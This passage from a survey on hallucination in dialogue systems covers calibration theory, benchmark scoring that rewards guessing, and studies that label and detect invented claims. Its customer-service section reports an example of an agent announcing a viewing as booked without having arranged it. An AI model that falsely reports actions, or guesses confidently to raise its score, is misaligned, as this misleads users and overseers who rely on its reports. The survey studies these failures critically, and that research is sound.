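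Calibration of this kind leads a model to guess. If biographies usually give a date of birth, a model that matches them will also give dates for people it has no data about. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its output would not resemble the training text, so δ would be large.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text helps less than one might expect, because a model can learn how often writers decline to answer and still guess whenever an answer fits the pattern of the text. Real training conversations also contain unsupported claims, which the theorem does not account for.

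Post-training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Under the theorem, an assistant can avoid hallucinating entirely only if its probabilities no longer match the text it learned from.

### The price of a wrong answer

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a model is certain to get 60 out of 100 questions right and has a one-in-four chance on each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, its expected score is 70, with 30 errors, and it ranks higher.

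Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots and uses a judge model to mark the replies out of 10. Under its guidelines, a fair reply that contains hallucinations scores 5 or 6. A reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and "I don't know" could well fall into that group.

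Deducting points for errors can make abstaining better than guessing. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), while abstaining scores zero. Answering has the higher expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
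|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version. In the example of 100 questions, a penalty of one point for each wrong answer cuts the guessing model's expected score from 70 to 40, below the abstaining model's 60.

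Exam boards have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in mainstream benchmarks instead of adding more special tests for hallucination. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, so a cautious model no longer has to score lower on ordinary accuracy.

### A hotel database and an open conversation

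According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates, made of a calculator and a fixed set of questions with stored answers. It can answer a stored question, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or do a calculation, such as 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for anything else.

A narrow booking service can come close to this design. It sells a finite number of rooms, so its operator can keep their details in a database, and templates can copy the values into replies. The database would also have to include the record of actions. If an entry is missing, the service can reply that it has no information. Even this system could quote an old price or misread a question. The theory also doesn't cover misunderstandings that the prompt can't settle, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines.

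The guarantee disappears when a language model writes the replies, even if its input includes the search results. The model still needs the database, because no training text contains an arbitrary fact like tonight's room price, and without the database the model could only guess it. If a search turns up nothing conclusive, a test that gives zero for both errors and abstentions still rewards guessing.

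A fixed store limits which questions a system can answer. Suppose a hotel's store answers 90 of every 100 questions that customers ask. The service refuses the other ten, perhaps about street noise or the weather in May, and can pass them to staff. An open-domain chatbot with a store of the same size would refuse almost everything. Even a far larger store would not contain a reply to a joke or a follow-up to someone's account of a bad day. Zhang and colleagues add that many knowledge bases exist, but choosing the right one for a given question is hard.

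Kalai and colleagues cite a more general version of this trade-off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the range of valid ones. A booking service can still do its job if it misses most of that range, but an open-domain system is meant to cover it.

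A single organisation can also price its errors more easily. If passing a question to staff costs £4 and a wrong answer costs £40 on average, the service should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Errors in open conversation have no fixed price. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and concede that users rarely state how certain they want an answer to be.

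### Proofs that errors are unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat both a language model and the truth as computable functions, meaning procedures that turn each input into an output. They say a model hallucinates if, no matter how long it is trained, it disagrees with the truth on at least one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every model, at every stage of its training, in the rows of a table, and every possible question in the columns. They then construct a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal, so every model is wrong on at least one question. If each correct answer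 also differs from the answers of all models higher up the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof and the fixed-store example are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Xu and colleagues allow the truth to be any computable function, including one built to contradict the models. Their proof shows that no model can be right in every possible world, which is a weaker claim than that a given model must be wrong about hotels in Cambridge. They also allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a mismatch, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat it as valid. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also state that their main theorem does not apply to systems with access to an external database, because these get information about the truth from outside their training examples. The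 proof therefore does not cover a grounded booking service.

The proof also doesn't account for how often people ask each question. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, show that a model's errors can be infinite in number and still have a total probability arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a model might fail on every message longer than a million characters, and almost no user would notice. Their guarantee requires enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. They don't assume that the truth has patterns a model could learn, so the data would have to cover nearly everything people are likely to type. In dialogue, the input is the whole conversation so far, so the number of possible inputs multiplies with every turn.

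Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, raises other objections to the 2024 proof. Real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and most questions have several correct answers because people can word the same meaning in different ways. He still agrees that hallucination is inevitable, but because a system in an open world has to generalise from limited experience, and some of its generalisations will be wrong. He uses "open world" to mean a world in which the future may not resemble the past and nobody has fixed the tasks in advance, which differs from the open-world assumption about databases. He expects errors to be more manageable in restricted domains, which fits the contrast between a booking service and open conversation.

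### Objections to abstention as a cure

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the preprint, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Bowen Xu argues against this remedy without naming Kalai and colleagues. In his view, a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if no record contains the answer. If it abstained on everything outside its records, it would be no better than an old-fashioned database search.

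This is a good objection to the fixed store but a weaker one to the scoring proposal. Under that proposal, a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold, so it may generalise freely as long as it is likely to be right. But the rule depends on accurate confidence. Bowen Xu makes a stronger argument here, pointing out that a second model trained to catch errors must itself generalise to new cases, and so will sometimes fail. The same applies to a model's estimate of its own reliability.

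*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers. All four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Comparing two answers and abstaining if they disagreed raised the scores, so overconfidence can be at least partly corrected.

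Changing the benchmarks may also leave other incentives in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* accepts the argument about scoring and extends it to reward models, which score a model's replies during post-training. If these favour fluent, confident replies, a model can raise its reward without becoming more accurate. Judge models add to the problem because they tend to prefer long answers and can miss subtle mistakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this fault in judges, but their penalties work only if the grader recognises a wrong answer.

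Proving that guessing maximises a score also doesn't prove that deployed models guess for that reason. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores to choose data, designs and training methods, which is plausible. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, even though the usual benchmarks gave it no credit for abstaining, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. To measure the incentive's strength, someone would have to train similar models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

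### Why the bounds give no rate for real conversations

Using the singleton theorem to estimate a particular chatbot's hallucination rate would require knowing how many facts appear only once in its training text. Even the developer, who has the text, would have to decide when two differently worded sentences state the same fact. The estimate would also describe the base model, whereas users talk to a post-trained assistant that may also search the web. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination, but confirming this link does not establish the rate for a chatbot in use.

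The theory counts a reply as an error if it contains a single falsehood. If each claim had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a one-claim reply would fail 5% of the time and a ten-claim reply about 40%. A chatbot's error rate therefore depends on how much it writes and what its users ask, neither of which appears in the proofs. Xu and colleagues' theorem contains no probabilities, and Suzuki and colleagues show only that the rate can fall towards zero with enough data, without estimating how close any existing system is to zero.

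## Conversations labelled by people

To measure how often a system hallucinates, someone has to read its conversations and check its claims. In most such studies, researchers give several annotators the same replies, a reference and a set of labels, then measure how often the annotators agree. The published rates are out of date, since most describe GPT-2, released in 2019, and other models of its time, or GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries from 2023 and 2024. The studies are still useful for tracing where unsupported claims come from, and they show how much a rate depends on the labels used.

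### Training conversations that went beyond their sources

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether dialogue models learn to hallucinate from their training data. They audited three datasets widely used to train knowledge-grounded systems, all made up of English conversations between crowdworkers. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one person plays a "wizard" who tells an "apprentice" about a topic. Before each reply, the wizard sees a Wikipedia passage averaging 27 words. CMU-DoG contains conversations about films, based on sections of Wikipedia articles. TopicalChat covers many subjects, and its writers received facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles.

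Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 replies from each dataset. They called a reply entailed if the passage supported everything in it, hallucinated if the passage did not support it, and partially hallucinated if it mixed the two. They labelled remarks such as "Sounds good" generic. They called a reply uncooperative if the passage supported it but it did not fit the conversation. For example, when an apprentice said they couldn't find a job and asked what the wizard did, the wizard recited a definition of marketing.

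This strict definition counts even true additions as hallucination, and here it also covers opinions, feelings and personal experiences. By this standard, 62.0% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contained some hallucination, as did 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat. The two annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.83 and 0.89 (0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement).

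Four trained crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucination in 74.4%. A 12-point gap between samples this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the crowdworkers probably applied the labels more strictly than the students did.

Between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, disclosed something subjective, so these figures do not mean that most of what the crowdworkers wrote was false. One wizard had a passage about how time travellers in stories change history, and replied that their favourite version of time travel was in a Harry Potter book. A person can say that truthfully, but a network that learns to imitate the reply can't, because it has no favourite book. Dziri and colleagues partly blame the data collection, which gave crowdworkers little incentive to stick to the passage.

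### Whether models made it worse

Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each dataset. GPT-2 was a general-purpose language model. DoHA processed the passage and the conversation separately, to make better use of the passage. CTRL was GPT-2 with added signals that steered it towards objective, supported sentences. The same two annotators labelled 200 replies from each model on each dataset.

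| Share of replies with any hallucination | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The paper concludes that models amplify the hallucination in their training data. The evidence is strong for GPT-2, which exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 points on every dataset. DoHA clearly exceeded the human rate only on TopicalChat. Its gaps of about 6 points on the other two datasets could easily be due to chance, with 200 replies in each group. CTRL roughly matched the human writers on two datasets and hallucinated far less than they did on the third. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the human replies came from the training sets and the models' replies from the test sets.

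On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of GPT-2's replies contained nothing that the passage supported, compared with 19.7% of the human replies. People usually mixed personal remarks with facts from the passage, whereas GPT-2 often left out the facts. In response to a question about cinematography, it generated a claim to be studying the subject in school and to have been doing photography for over 15 years.

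CTRL had the lowest hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia, but annotators marked 42.0% of its replies there as uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human replies. This was mostly because it copied large parts of the passage regardless of what the user had said.

### Rewriting the conversations

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of the same researchers, next tried to repair the data. For *FaithDial*, they hired ten trained crowdworkers to edit part of Wizard of Wikipedia. The editors replaced anything the passage did not support with a paraphrase of something it did support. If the passage could not answer a question, the wizard had to admit not knowing and continue with a related fact. The editors also made the wizard a bot. In one dialogue, a user asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard says it loves to surf, while the edited one replies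 that it is a virtual bot and can't, then describes what surfers do.

The editors changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies, producing 5,649 dialogues. Three new annotators judged 500 edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original dataset.

To test the effect of the edits, the researchers trained one copy of T5, a Google language model, on the original conversations and another on the edited ones in FaithDial. Three people rated 200 replies from each copy. They found hallucination in 55.8% of the first copy's replies and 23.2% of the second's, although the edited dataset was only a third as large. Among the faithful replies, they rated the second copy's as more cooperative (3.63 against 2.97 on a four-point scale) and more engaging (2.33 against 1.72). Because both copies had the same design, this comparison is much better evidence than the audit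 alone that training data matter.

The improvement carried over to other kinds of conversation, though less completely. On TopicalChat's test conversations, a model trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for one trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. In both cases, raters found the FaithDial model's faithful replies somewhat less cooperative.

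Models trained on FaithDial also learned to abstain. The best one responded appropriately to 83.2% of 200 questions whose answers were not in the passage, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data. The two models also differed in training method, so the data may not account for the whole difference. Kalai and colleagues warn that adding "I don't know" to training text may not teach a model when to decline. A model trained on FaithDial, however, could learn to decline when the passage in its input lacked the answer, a cue that an open-domain model without a passage does not have.

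These results also complicate the idea that models amplify the hallucination in their training data. T5 trained on the original conversations hallucinated in 55.8% of replies, less than the 71.4% that the FaithDial team found in that dataset. When trained on FaithDial, it hallucinated at about four times the rate in its training data, where only 5.6% of the replies the annotators checked were hallucinated. The raters and procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but T5 evidently still hallucinated a good deal more than its cleaned training data would explain.

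### Errors along a booking pipeline

In a task-specific system, annotators can check each module separately. Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, in *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, used ChatGPT for four modules in turn. A domain detector decides whether a request concerns restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis or attractions. The state tracker, policy and response generator then work as they do in the older chain of modules. The researchers took 500 samples, 100 per domain, from MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of the MultiWOZ booking dialogues. They collected three human labels for each output and used the majority label, but they report no figure for agreement.

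| Module | Hallucinated outputs, of 500 | Example of an error by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | 30 (6.0%) | Chooses "attraction" when a customer wants a taxi to a museum |
| State tracker | 85 (17.0%) | Enters a museum's name as an area of the city |
| Policy | 144 (28.8%) | Recommends a Middle Eastern restaurant when the database has no suitable one |
| Response generator | 88 (17.6%) | Offers "several options" for guesthouses when the dialogue act was to ask for an area |

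Pan and colleagues attribute the policy's high rate to its complex input. A dialogue act has to agree with the instructions, the conversation, the tracked state and the search results. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the input.

No single rate in the table describes a whole system. The examples suggest that each module received correct input from the dataset, rather than the previous module's output. If the modules failed independently, about 46% of requests would pass through all four without an error (0.94 × 0.83 × 0.712 × 0.824). The true share could be higher, because a difficult request may cause errors in several modules. Some errors would never reach the customer.

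Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors that people had marked. They trained a small detector on artificial errors, made by pairing requests with outputs that belonged to other requests. On the outputs with human labels, its accuracy was 95.9% for domains, 82.7% for states, 70.1% for dialogue acts and 81.4% for replies, which they describe as comparable to GPT-4 or better. However, marking every output as correct would have scored 94.0%, 83.0%, 71.2% and 82.4%. The detector was more accurate than this baseline for domains, but slightly less accurate for the other three modules.

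### From a misread slot to a false reply

The state tracker's error in the table comes from a conversation in which a customer wants a museum in the west of Cambridge. The assistant suggests two places, including Kettle's Yard, and the customer asks for the area, phone number and address of Kettle's Yard. The tracker should record museum as the type, Kettle's Yard as the name and west as the area, but ChatGPT recorded museum as the type and Kettle's Yard as the area.

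Suppose every later step works perfectly. The software searches for museums in an area called Kettle's Yard and finds none. The policy selects a dialogue act that reports no matches, and the generator writes, "There are no museums in that area." The sentence agrees with the dialogue act, which agrees with the search results. But to the customer, the system can't find a museum it recommended a moment ago. To find the fault, a checker has to go back to what the customer wrote.

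Pan and colleagues count any output inconsistent with its source as a hallucination. The tracker's source is the conversation, so they include the misread slot. This is defensible, because a price range the customer never mentioned is invented, and engineers need to know when a tracker fills one in.

But the label fits poorly if a hallucination is an unsupported claim in a reply. A slot value records what the customer wants, and the customer never sees it. Entering a museum's name as an area is a misunderstanding, like Jurafsky and Martin's 11:30 appointment. It may cause a hallucination if the system later denies that the museum exists.

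Distinguishing misunderstanding from hallucination helps with repairs. Reading the slots back to the customer would expose a misunderstanding, but it would not stop a policy from recommending restaurants missing from the database. On this view, the rates of 6.0% for domains and 17.0% for states measure misunderstanding, and the 17.6% for replies is closest to a hallucination rate. Some of the policy's errors would also become hallucinations when the system expressed them in a reply, but the paper does not report how many involved invented content rather than omissions.

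### Both settings in one study

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied one set of labels to both open-domain and task-specific dialogue. The researchers had two copies of GPT-3.5, or two copies of GPT-4, talk to each other for six to ten rounds. The conversations covered factual questions, everyday tasks, chit-chat between personas, and mathematical problems. In the factual and task conversations, one copy played the user. The researchers rewrote any of its lines that did not sound human, then had the models generate new replies.

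Annotators used five labels for errors:

- **Non-factual:** the reply conflicts with the facts of the world.
- **Incoherence:** the reply contradicts the user's input, an earlier turn or itself.
- **Irrelevance:** the reply departs from the topic or misunderstands the question.
- **Overreliance:** the model trusts a user's mistaken statement, or gives a serious answer to something unanswerable.
- **Reasoning error:** any mistake in the mathematical dialogues.

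This is a much broader idea of hallucination than an unsupported claim, since an irrelevant reply may invent nothing.

| Domain | Dialogues | With hallucination | Rate | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ("knowledge-grounded") | 371 | 172 | 46.4% | Non-factual |
| Task-oriented | 210 | 75 | 35.7% | Incoherence, irrelevance, overreliance |
| Chit-chat | 263 | 99 | 37.6% | Incoherence, irrelevance, overreliance |
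| Reasoning | 259 | 130 | 50.2% | Reasoning errors |

The gap of 1.9 percentage points between task-oriented dialogue and chit-chat could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in one direction to 11 in the other. If the true rates were identical, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about two-thirds of the time. Reliably detecting a real difference of 2 points would take roughly 9,000 dialogues of each kind.

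The 10.7-point gap between factual and task-oriented dialogue is harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers generated about 4,000 dialogues, discarded those with formatting problems or content that ignored the instructions, and removed similar ones to balance the numbers with and without hallucination. The final rates therefore partly reflect these choices and cannot show how often either model hallucinated in ordinary use.

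Despite their label, the "knowledge-grounded" conversations mainly tested what the models had stored in their parameters. The task-oriented conversations used scenarios from MultiWOZ and a collection of bus enquiries, apparently without a working database, so the similar hallucination rates for tasks and chit-chat can't be used to judge whether a database prevents hallucination. The models often got facts wrong when discussing them, but in tasks and chit-chat they mostly lost track of the conversation or went along with a mistake.

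Chen and colleagues also studied whether one error leads to another. In dialogues with hallucinations, a round that followed an earlier error was more likely than not to contain another. They interpret this as "snowballing", in which a model builds on its own mistakes. A difficult topic could produce the same pattern by causing errors throughout a conversation, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

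### What the detectors missed

Chen and colleagues then asked other systems which of the dialogues contained hallucinations. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of flagged dialogues that contained a hallucination) with recall (the share of hallucinated dialogues that the detector flagged). FOCUS is a specialised method that uses signs of uncertainty in a model's word probabilities.

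| Detector | Factual | Task-oriented | Chit-chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.8 | 43.4 | 32.3 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.2 | 45.0 | 49.7 | 60.6 |
| FOCUS | 47.2 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| Random labels | 42.3 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |

Random labels had about the same F1 as several of the detectors, partly because flagging many dialogues can raise F1 even when many of the flags are wrong. GPT-4 flagged few dialogues but was usually right when it did. On factual dialogues, its precision was 81% and its recall 32%, so it missed about two-thirds of the hallucinated ones. GPT-3.5, which had written most of the dialogues, marked nearly all of them as free of hallucinations.

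The paper concludes that models find factual errors and reasoning errors easier to detect than lapses in following the conversation. The scores support this for reasoning but not clearly for facts. GPT-4 scored only 2.4 points higher on factual dialogues than on tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on factual dialogues than on tasks or chit-chat. Access to Google search raised GPT-4's factual score to 55.4, and asking it to reason step by step raised its task score to 51.7.

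### Conversations with real users

Two copies of a model talking to each other may not behave like a person and a chatbot. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 400 conversations between real users and 25 models. Each conversation has two questions and two replies. The conversations come from a public collection gathered between April and August 2023, so these rates also describe older models.

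Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%). The rate reached 60% in conversations about mathematics and in those about dates and times. Of the 251 replies, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and only 9 with the rest of the conversation. Conflicts of the last kind may be rarer here than in DiaHalu's longer dialogues, where incoherence was common, because two exchanges give a model few chances to contradict itself.

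The headline rate depends heavily on the middle group. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamine, and the model explains what amphetamine is. Annotators counted this as a hallucination because the reply does not answer the question, although evading a question is different from inventing a claim. Counting only conflicts with facts reduces the rate from 31.4% to 19.6%.

The selection also limits what the figures can represent. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges. They removed many requests for stories and code, because the replies are hard to judge objectively, and chose the most typical conversations from each remaining topic. The resulting dataset is closer to ordinary use than DiaHalu but is not a random sample of what people ask.

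Users can also label their own conversations. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people used a chatbot in 2,124 conversations to plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. They marked the hallucinations they noticed in each reply. Outside annotators labelled another 1,856 conversations, in which a language model played the user, and found significantly fewer hallucinations.

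Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to people's more specific questions, such as requests for a weather forecast or a link to a course, which exposed the limits of the chatbot's knowledge. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison can't establish it because the two sets of conversations differed in other ways. The people talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's GPT models. The replies to people were also longer, averaging 1,308 words or word fragments per turn against 496, so they had more room for errors. Different people also judged the two sets.

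### When annotators disagree

The annotators of real conversations agreed less than those in earlier studies. Ren and colleagues report a kappa of 0.591, compared with 0.88 for DiaHalu. If about 31% of replies contain hallucinations, two annotators guessing at that rate would agree on 57% of replies by chance. A kappa of 0.591 then corresponds to agreement on about 82%, so a difference of a few points between two studies may come from the annotators rather than the chatbots. Only half of the 400 conversations had three annotators, and the rest had one.

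Differences in procedure explain some of the gap. DiaHalu's annotators discussed and corrected inconsistent labels before the researchers calculated kappa, so the kappa probably overstates how often people would agree when working alone. It is also much easier to check whether a 27-word passage supports a reply than to check an answer about physics against everything known about the subject.

Instructions also have a large effect on agreement. In *MEMERAG* (2025), people checked answers that models had written from retrieved documents. Annotators in a small trial agreed very little when they used a detailed list of error types. A shorter list raised agreement only to 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, another measure with a maximum of 1. The researchers then studied the disagreements and wrote a step-by-step procedure, after which agreement reached 0.81. Dialogue annotators face the same choices about opinions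 and shades of meaning, although this study did not use dialogue.

High agreement between annotators shows only that they applied a rule consistently. Dziri and colleagues count every personal opinion as a hallucination, which is an easy rule to apply, and their annotators agreed closely. A rule that counted only misleading statements would be closer to users' concerns, but annotators would have to guess what each user believed.

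Most of this work is in English. The 2025 paper *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* covers conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin. It uses mainly automatic scores, with a check by native speakers, who found mostly partial hallucinations in Mandarin and a mixture of partial and complete ones in Hindi and Farsi. In one Mandarin conversation, GPT-3.5 agreed that a dish was delicious although nobody had mentioned a dish.

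### Labelling procedures and customer service

Some of the newest collections label what an agent did as well as what it claimed. In *DialFork*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) use the term "procedural hallucination" for departures from the steps an agent should follow, even if every sentence is true. They generated 2,134 task dialogues in which a model followed the correct procedure. They then replayed each one 16 times, adding an instruction that made the agent go wrong at a chosen point, for example by skipping steps or pursuing a different goal.

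Thirty annotators read 428 of these conversations and rated how well each followed the procedure, before learning how the researchers had made the conversations. Correct dialogues averaged 94 out of 100. Dialogues with faults that broke the procedure outright averaged 14 when the agent went wrong from the start and 58 when it went wrong late. In 67% of cases, the annotators identified the exact turn where the fault began. People can evidently recognise such faults from a transcript, but the researchers planted all of them, so the study doesn't show how often agents make them in ordinary use.

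Many procedural faults are not hallucinations in the sense of unsupported claims. An agent that keeps asking a customer to confirm their name, for example, asserts nothing false. The two overlap when a skipped step leads to a false action claim. In one of Burdisso and colleagues' examples, an agent never asks which apartment the customer wants to see and then announces that the viewing is booked. The missing question strongly suggests that the claim is false, but only a log could confirm it. *AgentHallu* (2026) uses such records, though they come from runs by AI agents rather than ordinary conversations with customers. Its ten annotators compared each of 693 runs with the correct answer and traced any hallucination to its source.

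Labelling a company's own conversations by hand is expensive, so some projects use people only for doubtful cases. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), a judge model screens replies from a customer-service system. People check the replies it flags and write down the reasons for those they confirm. If the judge passes a reply, other language models check it, and if they agree, the reply enters the dataset as free of hallucination without a person reading it. This saves a great deal of work, and the human checks catch the judge's false alarms. But if all the models miss the same invented refund rule, the reply is recorded as correct and used to train the next version of the judge.

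## Automatic measures and how far they agree with people

Reading conversations by hand is too slow for a developer who changes a system every week, so most comparisons use software to score replies. Some measures count words or slots, while others use a second neural network to check whether the reference supports the reply. Researchers validate a measure by how often it agrees with people's labels on the same replies. Agreement depends heavily on whether the errors in the test are natural, meaning a system made them while generating a reply normally, or induced, meaning researchers planted them, for instance by swapping a name in a correct reply.

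### Counting slots

If a task-specific system turns dialogue acts into sentences, software can check whether each slot in the act appears in the sentence. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, did this for a system that described hotels and restaurants in San Francisco. They used the slot error rate:

slot error rate = (missing slots + redundant slots) ÷ slots in the dialogue act

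Their network wrote placeholders, so the program only had to match these against the act. Suppose an act contains four slots: the Pickwick's name, price range, area and phone number. A sentence that omits the phone number and adds a postcode has one missing slot and one redundant slot, so its rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 50%. Two quite different sentences have the same rate:

| Sentence | Missing | Redundant | Slot error rate |
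|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all four details | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Omits the phone number and adds a postcode | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Omits the phone number and the area | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Gives all four details and adds a postcode and a street address | 0 | 2 | 50% |

The single error rate treats missing and invented details as equal, even though a customer can ask for a missing detail but may rely on an invented one. A harmless repetition can also count as a redundant slot. Reporting missing and redundant slots separately would solve much of this problem with no extra work. The rate is also coarse for a single sentence. The dialogue acts that Wen and colleagues collected had about two slots on average, so one error typically adds around 50 percentage points.

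Exact matching can mislabel or miss an error when the network writes a value in ordinary words. In the Pickwick example from Ji and colleagues, the act gives only a name and a moderate price range. If the network writes "high" instead of the price placeholder, the program finds a slot missing and records a contradiction as an omission. If the network adds "in San Diego", the program finds no extra placeholder and gives the sentence a perfect score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that matching also doesn't work for yes-or-no slots, such as whether a hotel allows dogs, because the sentence contains no value to replace. Free parking and wifi are often yes-or-no slots too.

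### Scores computed on placeholders

For years, researchers compared task-specific systems using three scores on the MultiWOZ booking dialogues. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words a reply shares with the one a person wrote at the same point in the dialogue. Inform is the share of dialogues in which the last hotel, restaurant or train the system offers meets the customer's conditions. Success is the share in which the system also mentions every detail the customer wanted, such as a phone number.

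Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, point out that researchers calculate all three measures on text with placeholders instead of names. When a reply contains a placeholder for a hotel's name, the scoring program searches the database with the conditions recorded so far, picks a matching hotel at random and treats it as the system's offer.

Suppose a customer wants a cheap hotel in the north of Cambridge, and the system records both conditions and offers a hotel with a placeholder for its name. The scoring program picks a real hotel that fits, and the offer passes. A system that would fill the placeholder with an invented hotel name gets the same score, because the scoring program supplies the name. The scores therefore measure whether a system tracked the request and put placeholders in the right places, but not whether it would invent a name.

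Few researchers used other evaluations to fill this gap. Of the 13 systems that Nekvinda and Dušek reviewed, seven were evaluated with only these three scores, and just two had people evaluate whole dialogues. Only four of the 12 systems with available code included a script for replacing the placeholders in replies with real values. The systems also used five styles of placeholder, one of which labelled an art gallery's postcode as a restaurant postcode. Only 17.5% of test replies with at least one placeholder were the same in every style, so even the BLEU scores were not comparable.

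The scores are equally uninformative about other kinds of claim. The original database doesn't record which rooms or tables are free, so some researchers took the correct outcome from the human dialogue, while others let their systems confirm or refuse bookings at random. Newer tests with simulated customers check claims about actions by comparing the database's final state with the intended one. Every slot value in the MultiWOZ test dialogues also appears in the training or validation data, so a system could in theory memorise the whole database and score well without ever consulting it.

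### Comparing a sentence with its data

An entailment model can compare a sentence with its data without using placeholders. It is a neural network that reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability of each possible relation between them. The premise can entail the hypothesis (the hypothesis follows from it), contradict it, or do neither, in which case the relation is neutral.

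Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, check entailment in both directions. In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and a system writes, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." Simple templates first turn each fact into a sentence. A natural language inference model then tests whether the system's sentence entails each fact. It gives a probability of 97% for the location but only 4% for Blue Spice being a pub, so the check reports an omission. Next, the model tests whether all the facts together entail the system's sentence. The probability is only 11%, because the data don't mention children, so the check also reports a hallucination.

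This method separates the two errors that the slot error rate combines, but it doesn't reliably distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. The model gave the sentence about children a 72% probability of being a contradiction, although nothing in the data rules children out.

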